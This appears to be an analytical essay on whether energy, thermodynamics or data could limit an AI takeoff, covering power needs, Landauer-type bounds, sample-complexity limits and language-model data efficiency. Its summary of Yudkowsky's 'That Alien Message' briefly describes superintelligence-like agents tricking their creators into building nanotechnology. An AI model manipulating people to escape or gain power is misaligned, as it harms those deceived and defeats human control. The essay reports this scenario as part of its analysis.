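Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies together employ around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. Ten thousand AI workers using 8 million tokens a day each would need less than 3 megawatts. Ten million, or a thousand for every current employee, would need at most 2.8 gigawatts and possibly under 100 megawatts. In 2025, OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.1 million H100s, which would draw roughly a gigawatt, and used about 44% of it to run models. It could move much of that 44%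 to research without waiting for more electricity.

Running experiments would take far more electricity than running the AI researchers that design them. A training run on 100,000 Blackwell chips draws about 200 megawatts, so a gigawatt could support only five such runs at a time. But data centres already power runs of this size. A software-only takeoff could therefore begin with today's electricity supply, although the number of chips would limit how many experiments it could run.

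Electricity supply could affect when a takeoff begins. If AI has to improve before it can automate research, and that requires much larger training runs, a long wait for grid connections would delay the start. The delay would be shorter if better algorithms could substitute for larger runs, as they seem to have done for the Anthropic models that needed less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Later growth, by contrast, would depend on large numbers of AIs working throughout the economy. About 3.5 billion people have jobs, and the same number of AI workers, at 3 joules per token and 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day each, would use 850 to 8,500 terawatt-hours a year. The lower figure is close to what the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030, and the higher one is more than a quarter of the world's electricity. Cutting energy per task tenfold would bring even the higher figure within the 2030 projection.

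The supply of electricity would limit growth beyond that point, or much faster growth. Suppose a company with one gigawatt wanted its AI to do a thousand times as much work a year later, while the energy per task fell thirteenfold. It would need 77 gigawatts, more than all the world's data centres used on average in 2025. The IEA expects data centres to add about 59 gigawatts in five years. Unless the company cut the energy per task much further, the amount of AI work would grow only as fast as efficiency and new power stations allowed, however many chips the factories made. Once built, robots that made solar panels as quickly as Binder's design suggests would remove this limit.

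Electricity supply is therefore unlikely to stop a takeoff from starting, but it could well slow AI's later spread through the economy for at least a few years. The delay would come from the time it takes to build power stations and lines rather than the Landauer limit, since even the best possible conventional chips would use more than a hundred thousand times the energy that limit requires.

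## The least energy that learning must use

The Landauer limit for a training run depends on how much arithmetic the run needs, and a better algorithm might need far less. A minimum energy for learning itself would be a firmer constraint on takeoff, because it would apply to every algorithm. Since 2012, physicists have derived several such minimums, all tiny compared with the energy that AI training uses.

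### Memories that don't help

Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, studied a small physical system, such as a molecule, that responds to a changing signal. Because the system responds, its state carries a partial record of the signal. Some of that record helps to predict what the signal will do next, and the rest is useless. Each time the signal changes, the system wastes on average

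wasted work = kT ln 2 × (I_mem − I_pred)

where I_mem is the mutual information, in bits, between the system's state and the signal's present value, and I_pred is the mutual information between the same state and the signal's next value. The system usually wastes more energy as it settles after each change, so over a long run the sum of these amounts is a lower bound.

Suppose the signal is always 0 or 1 and has a 90% chance of staying the same at each step. A system that records the present value perfectly has one bit of information about the present but only 0.53 bits about the next value, so it wastes at least 0.47 kT ln 2 of energy per step. If the signal were a series of fair coin flips, the record would contain no information about the next value, and the system would waste at least kT ln 2 per step. Still and colleagues concluded that a computer with a memory can approach the Landauer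 limit only if its memory is as predictive as possible.

Their proof assumes that the system starts in equilibrium, stays in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature, and never influences the signal. An AI that chose its own experiments would break the last assumption. *Prediction and Power in Molecular Sensors* (2017) adds that the proof requires the system to lose free energy, the energy available for work, whenever it settles. Quenneville and Sivak studied simple models in *Energy Dissipation and Information Flow in Coupled Markovian Systems* (2018) and found that useless memory accounts for all the waste when the signal changes very slowly, but only part of it when the signal changes faster.

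Good predictions can also yield energy. Boyd, Crutchfield and colleagues (2024), in *Thermodynamic Overfitting and Generalization*, analysed a machine that extracts work from patterns in a sequence of L bits:

work extracted = kT × (L ln 2 + ln p)

where p is the probability that the machine's internal model gives to the sequence. The machine that gets the most work from its training data is therefore the one whose model makes those data most likely, which is also a standard way to choose a model in machine learning. Overfitting then wastes energy. A machine trained on ten 0s in a row might give a 1 no chance at all, and by the formula the first 1 it met would take an infinite amount of work. Boyd and colleagues avoided this by penalizing complex models during training.

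### Information gained and entropy produced

Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, asked how much a neural network can learn for a given amount of heat. They modelled a single artificial neuron that learns to give the right yes-or-no label to each of a set of patterns. Its weights behave like particles in a fluid. A learning rule pushes them, friction resists, and thermal noise jostles them. Goldt and Seifert proved that

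information learned ≤ (entropy gained by the weights + heat released ÷ T) ÷ (k ln 2)

The information learned is the mutual information between the true labels and the neuron's answers, in bits, summed over all patterns. The right-hand side is the total entropy that the weights produce, also in bits. The proof assumes that the labels are random, the weights start in equilibrium, the noise is independent across weights, and the learning rule gets no feedback from the neuron's answers.

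Learning can release little heat while it happens. With a strong enough push on its weight, a neuron with one weight can learn one label well enough to answer correctly about 97% of the time. By Goldt and Seifert's formula, applying that push suddenly releases 8 kT of heat, but building it up over a hundred times the weight's natural settling time releases only 0.16 kT, well below the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT. The inequality still holds because the weight now depends on a random label, which makes its position harder to predict and so raises its entropy. Returning the weight to its original state so that it can learn something else requires removing that entropy, which releases heat.

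Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, extended this result from labels to structure, meaning facts about the process that produced the data. A learner that sees the world only through data can't gain more information about the process than about the data. If it also reuses its memory, so that the memory's entropy doesn't rise from one round of learning to the next, then

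bits of structure learned per joule of heat ≤ 1 ÷ (kT ln 2) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰

Takahashi and Hayashi also showed that this bound fails if someone supplies the learner with blank memory and the energy used to prepare it isn't counted. Suppose n bits describe the environment and the learner has n blank bits, all 0. The learner flips each blank bit whose counterpart in the description is 1, and its memory then holds a perfect copy. This operation is reversible, so it could in principle release almost no heat if it ran slowly enough. The bound holds again when the energy used to prepare the blank memory is included.

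This loophole would save very little energy. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights uses 1.6 × 10¹³ bits of memory, and clearing those bits at the Landauer limit would take about 5 × 10⁻⁸ joules.

### Fitting a line

D'Ambrosia and colleagues calculated the minimum for one of the simplest kinds of learning, fitting a straight line through the origin to a set of points. The learner takes in n pairs of numbers, x and y, and keeps only the slope of the line. If it erases the data afterwards,

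least energy = kT ln 2 × (entropy of the data − entropy of the fitted slope)

They assumed that x and the noise in y both follow bell curves, and that the computer stores each number in a standard 32-bit format. A number drawn from a bell curve around zero has about 26.5 bits of entropy. If half the variation in y comes from x and half from noise, knowing x removes half a bit of uncertainty about y, so each pair has about 52.4 bits of entropy. A thousand pairs have 52,400 bits, while the slope has at most 32. The minimum energy is therefore almost proportional to the number of data points, and for a thousand points it is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules.

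About 90% of that energy comes from the precision of the stored numbers. Their last digits are close to random, so they have a lot of entropy but contain almost no information about the slope. Switching to bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI that keeps fewer digits, would reduce the minimum by a factor of about 2.6. Less noisy data would also reduce it, because x would then predict y more accurately.

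D'Ambrosia and colleagues found nearly the same minimum for fitting a line by gradient descent, the batch-by-batch method that trains large AI models. Each update starts from the slope the previous one produced, so the entropies of all the intermediate slopes cancel, leaving the entropy of all the data minus that of the final slope. If every batch is new, the minimum rises with each update, even after the slope stops improving.

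More data also brings diminishing returns. With the exact formula for the best slope, the average squared error of a prediction is 10% above the unavoidable noise after 12 data points and 1% above it after 102. The extra 90 points improve accuracy modestly but make the minimum energy about 8.5 times as large.

### A frontier training run

If a developer trains a large language model on 10¹⁴ tokens, each carrying at most 17 bits, erasing all of that text at the Landauer limit would take at most about 5 × 10⁻⁶ joules, enough to lift a half-milligram grain of sand by one metre. Subtracting the entropy of the finished model would barely change this figure, because a trillion 16-bit weights hold only about 1% as many bits as the text. The true minimum is lower because ordinary text is partly predictable.

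An actual run might draw 100 megawatts for 100 days, or about 9 × 10¹⁴ joules. That is roughly what the 100,000 chips that trained GPT-6 Astra would use in that time, without cooling or other equipment. The gap is about 20 orders of magnitude. Taking 10²⁷ FLOP for the run, and Forethought's low count of ten bit erasures per operation, splits it into two parts:

| | Energy | Compared with the row above |
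|---|---|---|
| Erasing 10¹⁴ tokens once, at the Landauer limit | 5 × 10⁻⁶ joules | |
| Performing 10²⁷ FLOP, at the Landauer limit | 3 × 10⁷ joules | 6 × 10¹² times |
| Running the data centre | 9 × 10¹⁴ joules | 3 × 10⁷ times |

The larger part of the gap comes from the algorithm. D'Ambrosia and colleagues' formula covers only the computation's inputs and outputs. But training performs about 10¹³ FLOP per token, and the chips overwrite nearly all the intermediate results, erasing about 10¹⁴ bits for each 17-bit token. The rest comes from hardware that uses far more energy per operation than the Landauer limit requires.

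Takahashi and Hayashi tried their measure on two models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Both were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, but one had 410 million parameters and the other had a billion. On a standard test, the larger model needed 2.98 bits to encode each token, compared with 3.44 for the smaller one. That saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens of text. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the gain was about 0.1 bits per joule, more than 21 orders of magnitude below their limit. But this result depends heavily on the amount of text assumed, which is a convention. With a trillion tokens instead of a billion, the same two models would have scored 100 bits per joule. Takahashi and Hayashi attribute the diminishing returns from larger training runs to algorithms and engineering rather than thermodynamics.

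These minimums are far too low to slow a takeoff. Suppose software became 12 orders of magnitude more efficient, Forethought's original midpoint estimate, and chips became 207 times as efficient as an H100, Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit. The training run would then take about 4 joules, still almost a million times the energy needed to erase its data. The minimum would also fall if the software needed less data.

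### The steps in between

A bound that mattered for takeoff would have to include the intermediate steps of a computation, which researchers have only begun to study. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, which Wolpert co-wrote, examines the heat that a circuit releases beyond the Landauer minimum for the whole computation. One example is a circuit that checks whether n random bits are all 1. If it combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, it needs only ten rounds for 1,024 bits, but the excess heat grows in proportion to n. Taking in the bits one at a time requires 1,023 steps but keeps the excess below a fixed amount for any n.

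A large excess of heat in one circuit design doesn't prove that the task requires it. For example, when a well-known sorting network puts n different numbers in order, its heat above the Landauer minimum grows faster with n than the minimum itself. Another kind of circuit can do the same job with no excess, provided that every initial order is equally likely.

Part of the excess is energy that a device wastes on inputs it isn't matched to. *Thermodynamic characterization of message-passing* (2026) treats this waste as recurring each time an algorithm repeats a step, and a training run repeats the same kind of update millions of times. *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2023) points out that the size of the waste depends on how engineers build the computer, not only on the algorithm.

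Other kinds of hardware would have different minimums. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (Tkachenko, 2025) models a network whose layers act on one another like springs. Changing its input slowly enough takes no net work, so running the trained network has no minimum energy. Even at its fastest working speed, the network needs only about kT for each unit in its widest layer. But training has a minimum, because writing each parameter takes a few kT however slowly it happens. Rewriting a trillion parameters for each of 10¹⁴ tokens, at 3 kT per parameter, would take about a million joules, or a third of a kilowatt-hour. Rewriting them once every 4 million tokens would take only about a third of a joule.

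Mantilla Calderón and Aspuru-Guzik (2025), in *Learning with springs and sticks*, simulated a mechanical learner made of hinged sticks, with springs pulling them towards the data points. When the springs were too weak, thermal noise prevented the device from learning. The least free energy it had to release to learn rose with the number of sticks, the temperature and the friction. They suspect that other physical learners have similar thresholds, but haven't proved it.

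Nobody has yet proved a minimum energy for training a capable model that holds for every algorithm running within a practical amount of time and memory. D'Ambrosia and colleagues leave models with more than one parameter to future work. A general proof would have to show that every training method, including those not yet invented, erases at least a certain number of bits. It would also have to assume limits on time and memory, since a reversible computer could otherwise avoid most of the erasures.

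The speed of learning is also limited. *Speed Limits for Deep Learning* (2023) derives a minimum training time from how far the weights have to move and how much entropy they produce on the way. This entropy comes from a mathematical description of the weights' motion and doesn't measure a chip's heat. *Speed limits for information acquisition in stochastic learning dynamics* (Kobayashi and Dechant, 2026) derives a limit on how much a model can learn from one update of gradient descent. In the paper's simplest test, a model learned the slope of a line from batches of 100 noisy points. At its fastest, each update added as much information about the slope as the batch contained, enough to estimate it to within about 0.05. Faster chips could process the batches sooner, but learning more from each update would take larger batches or less noisy data.

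## The fewest examples a learner could need

Energy puts almost no limit on learning, but data might. Information theory gives a minimum amount of data for each thing an AI could learn, whatever the algorithm and however fast the chips. These minimums limit sample efficiency, which is how well a learner performs for a given amount of data.

### Ruling out hypotheses

A learner needs log₂ N bits to pick out one of N equally likely hypotheses, so a million hypotheses require at least 20 yes-or-no answers. A laboratory could reach the log₂ N minimum when searching for one infected person among 1,024. It would mix samples from half of them, test the mixture, and repeat with whichever half contained the infection. Ten tests would be enough, whereas testing people one at a time could take more than a thousand.

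Fano's inequality, which dates from the early 1950s, applies to learners with too little information. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, give a form that amounts to

chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (bits learned + 1) ÷ log₂ N

The number of bits learned is the mutual information between the right answer and the learner's guess, which can't exceed the information the data provide about the answer. If the data provide ten bits about which of a million hypotheses is true, the learner will be wrong at least 45% of the time. It will usually do much worse, since ten yes-or-no answers leave nearly a thousand candidates. The 45% bound is lower because it must also hold in the most favourable case, in which the data identify the right hypothesis half the time and otherwise reveal nothing.

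Unreliable answers raise the minimum. A test that gives the wrong result 10% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits, so finding one hypothesis in a million with near certainty takes at least 38 tests instead of 20. If the test is wrong 40% of the time, it takes almost 700. A learner that chooses each test based on earlier results may get closer to these minimums, but it can't go below them.

Many learners can't choose their questions and have to make do with random examples. The textbook *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives a number of examples that is always enough:

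examples = (ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of exceeding it. The proof is short. A bad hypothesis, meaning one with an error rate above ε, has less than a (1 − ε)^m chance of getting all m random examples right, and this is less than e^(−εm). The chance that any of up to N bad hypotheses gets them all right is therefore less than N × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

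If each hypothesis takes a million bits (125 kilobytes) to write down, there are N = 2^1,000,000 possible hypotheses, and ln N is about 693,000. For an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, about 69 million examples are enough. Reducing the chance of failure to one in a billion would take fewer than 2,000 more.

This calculation assumes that one of the hypotheses fits every example. If none does, perhaps because some labels are wrong, the number of examples rises to (2/ε²) × ln(2N/δ), according to the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009).

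| Learning a million-bit hypothesis | Yes-or-no examples |
|---|---|
| Identifying it exactly, if every answer halves the possibilities | 1 million |
| Reaching 1% error from random examples, if one hypothesis fits them all | 69 million |
| Coming within one percentage point of the best hypothesis, if none fits them all | 14 billion |

The million is a true minimum. The two larger numbers are guaranteed to be enough, but a learner with good reason to favour some hypotheses over others may need far fewer examples. Random examples are less efficient partly because they become less informative as the learner improves. Once it is right 99% of the time, a typical example gives it only about 0.08 bits of new information.

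### Noise

Suppose someone wants to know how often a bent coin lands heads. After n tosses, the observed share of heads typically differs from the true share p by about √(p(1 − p)/n). For 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.96 times that. If the coin is close to fair, a margin of one percentage point requires

n = 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 9,600 tosses

A more intelligent observer would need just as many tosses. The tosses are independent, so their order adds no information about the coin beyond the number of heads. Recording 9,600 tosses can take 9,600 bits, but if every bias was equally likely beforehand, only about six of those bits are information about the bias, and the rest are due to chance. A margin of error ten times smaller would take a hundred times as many tosses, or nearly a million.

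An observer could do better by collecting different data, for instance by measuring the coin's shape. The same is true in a laboratory. If a balance has a random error of one milligram, reducing the error to a hundredth of a milligram takes 10,000 weighings. A balance ten times as precise would need only 100. If the balance always reads slightly too high, repeating the measurement won't correct it, and someone has to find the fault.

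Clinical trials work on the same principle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

patients per group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the death rates without and with the drug.

| Death rate without the drug | With the drug | Patients in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 860 |
| 10% | 9% | 27,000 |
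| 40% | 36% | 4,600 |

A trial of a drug that prevents one death in ten needs 27,000 patients if 10% of them would die without it, but only 4,600 if 40% would. An AI could shrink the trial by finding patients at higher risk or a blood test that shows the effect earlier and more clearly, and it might also invent a drug that works much better. But better analysis alone couldn't get the precision of 27,000 patients from 1,000 similar ones, and the AI would still have to wait for the outcomes.

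### Solomonoff's bound

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting any kind of data, written as a string of 0s and 1s. It gives every possible computer program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards programs whose output doesn't match the data so far, then gives each possible next bit a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that output it. After ten 0s, for example, a program that prints 0 forever usually has more weight than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s, because the second program needs extra code to count the 0s.

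Solomonoff proved 14 years later that this method learns very quickly:

total expected squared error ≤ K × ln 2 ÷ 2

K is the length of the shortest program that generates the data. If the data are partly random, the program generates their probabilities instead. The error of each prediction is the difference between the predicted and true probabilities that the next bit is 1, and the total covers every prediction the method will ever make. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a figure twice as large because it adds the errors for 0 and for 1. Its figure also includes a small constant.

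When the data contain no randomness, the method makes at most K wrong guesses, where K is the length in bits of the shortest correct program. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−K). Each time the method favours the wrong bit, at least half the total weight belongs to programs that are now ruled out, so the correct program's share at least doubles. It can double only K times before it reaches 100%. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data, the method will make at most 1,000 wrong guesses, even if the data go on forever.

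No computer can carry out this method exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, show that a computer could produce a series of estimates that eventually approach the right probability. But there would be no way to calculate how close the estimates had come.

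Even a rough version is impractical if it has to try every program. There are about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ programs 200 bits long, and Lloyd's hypothetical one-kilogram computer, working at the limits of physics, would need almost a century to spend one operation on each. Practical methods therefore search only a small fraction of the programs. Legg (2006) notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that they need considerably more data than the ideal.

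They can also fail badly in unusual cases. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) considered a predictor whose average score is within η bits of the ideal one's. Its extra error is at most about η when averaged over all environments, with simpler ones counting for more. But in a particular environment whose shortest program has K bits, the extra error can be as high as roughly η × 2^K. If η is a thousandth of a bit and K is 30, that is about a million bits. For example, the predictor might guess at random after some very rare opening, which adds almost nothing to its average error. In an environment that always begins that way, it would keep guessing at random for a very long time.

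### What a learner has to assume

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that in a sufficiently odd language, the program for "ten 0s and then 1s" is shorter than the one for "0s forever", so after ten 0s Solomonoff prediction would predict a 1. With enough data, predictions based on different languages converge. But Neth argues that computable approximations don't always converge, so a method that runs on a real computer can't guarantee that the choice of language will eventually stop mattering. The choice matters most when data are scarce, because there is little evidence to correct it.

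The no-free-lunch theorems show that without any such preference, the examples a learner has seen don't help it predict the ones it hasn't. Suppose each of 1,000 objects has a yes-or-no label and a learner has seen 999 of the labels. If every possible labelling is equally likely, the last label is as likely to be yes as no, whatever the other 999 were. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that all learners are equally accurate on unseen examples when averaged over all possible problems, which means 50% accuracy for yes-or-no labels.

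This doesn't rule out general-purpose learners, because real problems are unlike randomly chosen ones, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Almost all random strings are impossible to compress. The chance that a random string can be produced by a program 100 bits shorter is at most about one in 10³⁰. But the researchers used neural networks to compress the labels of many real datasets to well below their original size. Networks designed for images even learned from tables of airline delays and advertising clicks rearranged into pictures.

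A learner that favours short descriptions needs fewer examples when the answer is simpler. Goldblum and colleagues use a formula under which 3.5 million examples are enough to be 95% sure that a 1,000-bit rule's error rate on new cases is at most one percentage point higher than on those examples. A million-bit rule would need 3.5 billion. The formula doesn't include the size of the model that found the rule, so a huge network can learn from relatively few examples if what it learns is simple. Any bound of this kind depends on how well the learner's preferences suit the world it is in.

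### *That Alien Message*

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from very little data. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second. The changes form a binary message, which stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits. Researchers work out that it is a picture.

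People spend ten years studying the first picture. A second picture then shows that things in the first have moved, and a third, ten years later, shows how they accelerate. By the fifth, people understand the physics of the senders' universe well enough that the picture looks almost exactly as they expected. Much later, after learning to communicate with the slow-witted senders, people trick them into building nanotechnology. The whole process takes half a billion years for the people and three days for the senders.

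The people in the story stand for an AI that thinks much faster and better than we do. Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can learn, since one more bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks this limit still allows a learner to infer an enormous amount from very little data. The first four pictures contain about 17 million bits. If every bit halved the possibilities, they could single out one hypothesis from a set whose size is a number about five million digits long. Neighbouring parts of the pictures are similar, so the pictures carry less information than this, but the laws of physics are short enough that it might still be ample.

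Yudkowsky then makes the bolder claim that, in our own world, a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He allows that it might not be the leading hypothesis.

His view has some historical support. Einstein built general relativity on geometry that Bernhard Riemann had invented decades earlier, without any thought of gravity. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein had too few observations to have found the theory by generalizing from data, but doubts that language models could make a similar leap. In some fields, thought can replace data altogether. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) give the example of AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games without learning from any human games. The rules already determined which moves were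 good, so it needed only computation to find them.

### What the apple leaves out

Nobody is given the laws of the physical world, and what a camera records may fit more than one set of laws. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, a computational physicist tested the apple example. The video would show things accelerating downwards, which fits Newton's law of gravity but also fits a room inside an accelerating spaceship or a floor that pulls on everything equally. Newton's explanation requires an object off screen about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view.

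Two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against Newton's law of gravity, because they don't visibly approach each other. At half a metre apart, two 100-gram apples attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds. The physicist's figure is a tenth of this because of an error in dividing by the apple's mass. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, roughly seven billion times the force between the apples.

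More video wouldn't help much. If the breeze varied at random from one frame to the next, averaging it down to the strength of the attraction would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ frames, or sixty billion years of video at 30 frames a second. In practice, the apples would also alter the flow of air between them, which could push them together or apart, and averaging can't remove a steady push. Henry Cavendish was able to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s because he had built an apparatus that produced the right data, using a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts.

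Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. For an apple that falls one metre, their predictions differ by roughly a nanometre, and a tiny change in the assumed strength of gravity would hide the difference. Astronomers told the theories apart using precise observations of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing close to the sun.

The physicist illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and a field of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity. If two worlds with different laws would produce the same pixels, those pixels give no information about which world is real.

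A commenter defended Yudkowsky, arguing that both theories predict the same fall, so the video favours neither, and that general relativity may be about as simple as Newton's theory when written as an equation. The defence is fair, since Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration. But then the theory comes from mathematics, and the apple does little to support it. The clocks on navigation satellites need a correction for relativity, and an engineer who had seen only the apple wouldn't know whether to apply it.

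New data are also crucial in the story. After ten years of work on the first picture, the researchers still have two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture are enough to discredit one.

### The computing it would take

Data can contain an answer that no realistic computer could extract. Finzi and colleagues discuss pseudorandom generators, short programs that turn a secret number into a long stream of bits. If the program and its secret number totaled 10,000 bits, Solomonoff's method would make at most 10,000 wrong guesses about the stream. Cryptographers believe that for a good generator, a learner with realistic computing power would be wrong half the time, however much of the stream it saw. Trying every possible 256-bit secret would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

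The generator is an extreme case, because natural systems aren't designed to hide their laws. Chaotic systems such as the weather are more typical. Nobody can predict their exact state far ahead, but a learner can still find useful statistical patterns in them.

OMN (2023) argues in *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* that a learner has to build its inferences step by step and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge it already has. A superintelligence that knew nothing about the world would therefore be a contradiction in terms. A reader of *that alien message the animation*, a 2024 adaptation of the story, objected that the people in the story have a whole universe to compute and experiment with, whereas an AI has only the hardware humans give it.

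The second objection is weaker than it looks, because the people in the story reason as scientists do instead of trying every program. Suppose a million of them worked on the pictures for the forty years before the fifth one arrived. At 3 joules per token and 800,000 tokens per working day, one gigawatt could run about 36 million AI workers, which would do those 40 million years of work in a little over a year. If AI could do research of that quality, limits on computing power alone wouldn't prevent it from doing the story's forty years of physics. The AI would also start with everything people have published, including Cavendish's measurements and the observations of Mercury. But it would still need the 27,000 patients to answer a question that no existing data can answer, such as whether a new drug reduces deaths from 10% to 9%.

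## How much current AI learns from its data

Language models need far more text than people do, so they are probably far above the minimum that information theory allows. A child who hears 15,000 words a day hears about 110 million by age 20, or roughly 150 million tokens. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) puts GPT-4's training text at about 10¹³ tokens, some 70,000 times as many. If the child also read for two hours a day from age six, the ratio would still be nearly 30,000.

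### Evolution, eyesight and breadth

Some of the difference comes from evolution, which gave the child a head start. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so it can hold at most six billion bits. Ord estimates that for most of its training a model can learn about three bits from each token. At that rate, a model could learn as many bits from only two billion tokens of text. Evolution may still explain much of the gap, because a genome can describe a better way to learn instead of listing facts, and even a short description could save an enormous amount of data. If so, the instructions for a far more efficient learner fit into 750 megabytes, and AI researchers might find something comparable.

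Sight can't be the main reason that people need so little text, because people who have been blind from birth still learn to speak, read and do science. A sighted child does receive more raw data by age four than GPT-4's training text contains, but most of it is repetitive. Each eye sends the brain roughly ten million bits a second, or about 6 × 10¹⁴ bits over the 16,000 hours or so that a child is awake before turning four. GPT-4's training text, at 16 bits per token, comes to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

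Breadth of knowledge may matter more. GPT-4 learned about Ming dynasty politics, fashion and particle physics from the same training run, and no person knows that much about so many subjects. One can account for this by comparing how much information GPT-4 and a person each store.

In 2025, John Morris and colleagues measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random strings. Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The models could hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, and storing the parameters as 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised this only slightly. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier trained models on facts in made-up biographies and found that they could store about two bits per parameter if they saw each fact around a thousand times, but only about one bit per parameter if they saw it a hundred times.

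By Ord's figures, GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, they could hold 3.6 trillion bits, or about 0.4 bits per token of training text. (Ord gets three bits per token because he counts all the computer memory the parameters occupy.) The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986 that an adult remembers about a billion bits, which is around seven bits per token heard. On this measure, a person learns about 20 times as much from each token as GPT-4 did, instead of 70,000 times. The comparison is very rough, because much of what people remember didn't come from language and GPT-4 may not have filled its capacity. But it suggests that breadth accounts for a large part of the gap.

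### Getting more from the same text

Developers have good reason to use text more efficiently. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computing used for pretraining grows fourfold. After five years, developers would have a thousand times as much computing and only 16% more text. Kim and colleagues therefore tested how much a model could learn if computing were unlimited but text were limited to 200 million tokens, which is not much more than the child hears by the age of 20.

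Each model was judged by its loss on text it hadn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it after the first three words, and the model's loss is the average over all tokens. A probability of 1/30 gives a loss of 3.4. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a model with an average loss of 3.4 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

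Kim and colleagues began with the usual remedies for a shortage of text, which are to repeat it and to make the model bigger. Both helped at first. Then the models began to fit the peculiarities of the training text, and their loss on new text rose. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. What fixed this was much stronger weight decay, a rule that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. For the largest models, the best setting was about 30 times the standard one. Bigger models then did consistently better, and the loss closely followed

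loss = 0.05 ÷ N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. On this curve even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 3.43.

Kim and colleagues trained several models of 300 million parameters on the same text, each with a different random start and a different order of text, and averaged their predictions. Three models were enough to beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size. This is probably because each model relies on only some of the useful patterns in the text, and different models miss different ones.

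| Method, with 200 million tokens | Predicted lowest loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| One infinitely large model | 3.43 | 31 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | 28 |
| The same, with more repetition and less weight decay | 3.27 | 26 |

Combining larger models with larger ensembles should do better still. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the combination. Getting most of an ensemble's benefit need not take much computation at run time, because a single small model that they trained to imitate eight others kept 83% of it. In a more practical test, they trained existing models further on mathematical text. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat the default method with all 73 billion, which they put at a 17.5-fold saving in data.

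The fivefold figure is an extrapolation to infinite size from runs that used a tiny fraction of a frontier model's data, although the fitted trends suggest that the saving would persist with more text. Fivefold is also far less than a gap of 70,000, and less than even a gap of 20. But the figure came from two old techniques, and nobody has reason to think they are the best available. Both save data by using more computing, which is worthwhile in a subject where little has been written, but not for a software-only takeoff where text is plentiful and chips are scarce.

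### One bit per attempt

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the approaches that earned a reward. Ord's essay argues that this gives the model far less information to learn from than pretraining does.

GPT-4 has about 100,000 possible tokens, so identifying the next one takes about 16 bits. Once a model has learned how common each token is, the next one provides about 11 bits, and late in training about three. If a reinforcement learning task has only two outcomes, pass and fail, one attempt provides on average at most the entropy of the outcome, which depends on how often the model passes:

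| Share of attempts that pass | Most information per attempt | Attempts needed per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.47 bits | 2 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.08 bits | 12 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.011 bits | 88 |

Easy tasks are as uninformative as nearly impossible ones. Ord points out that this makes it slow to train a fairly reliable model to be very reliable, as many practical uses require.

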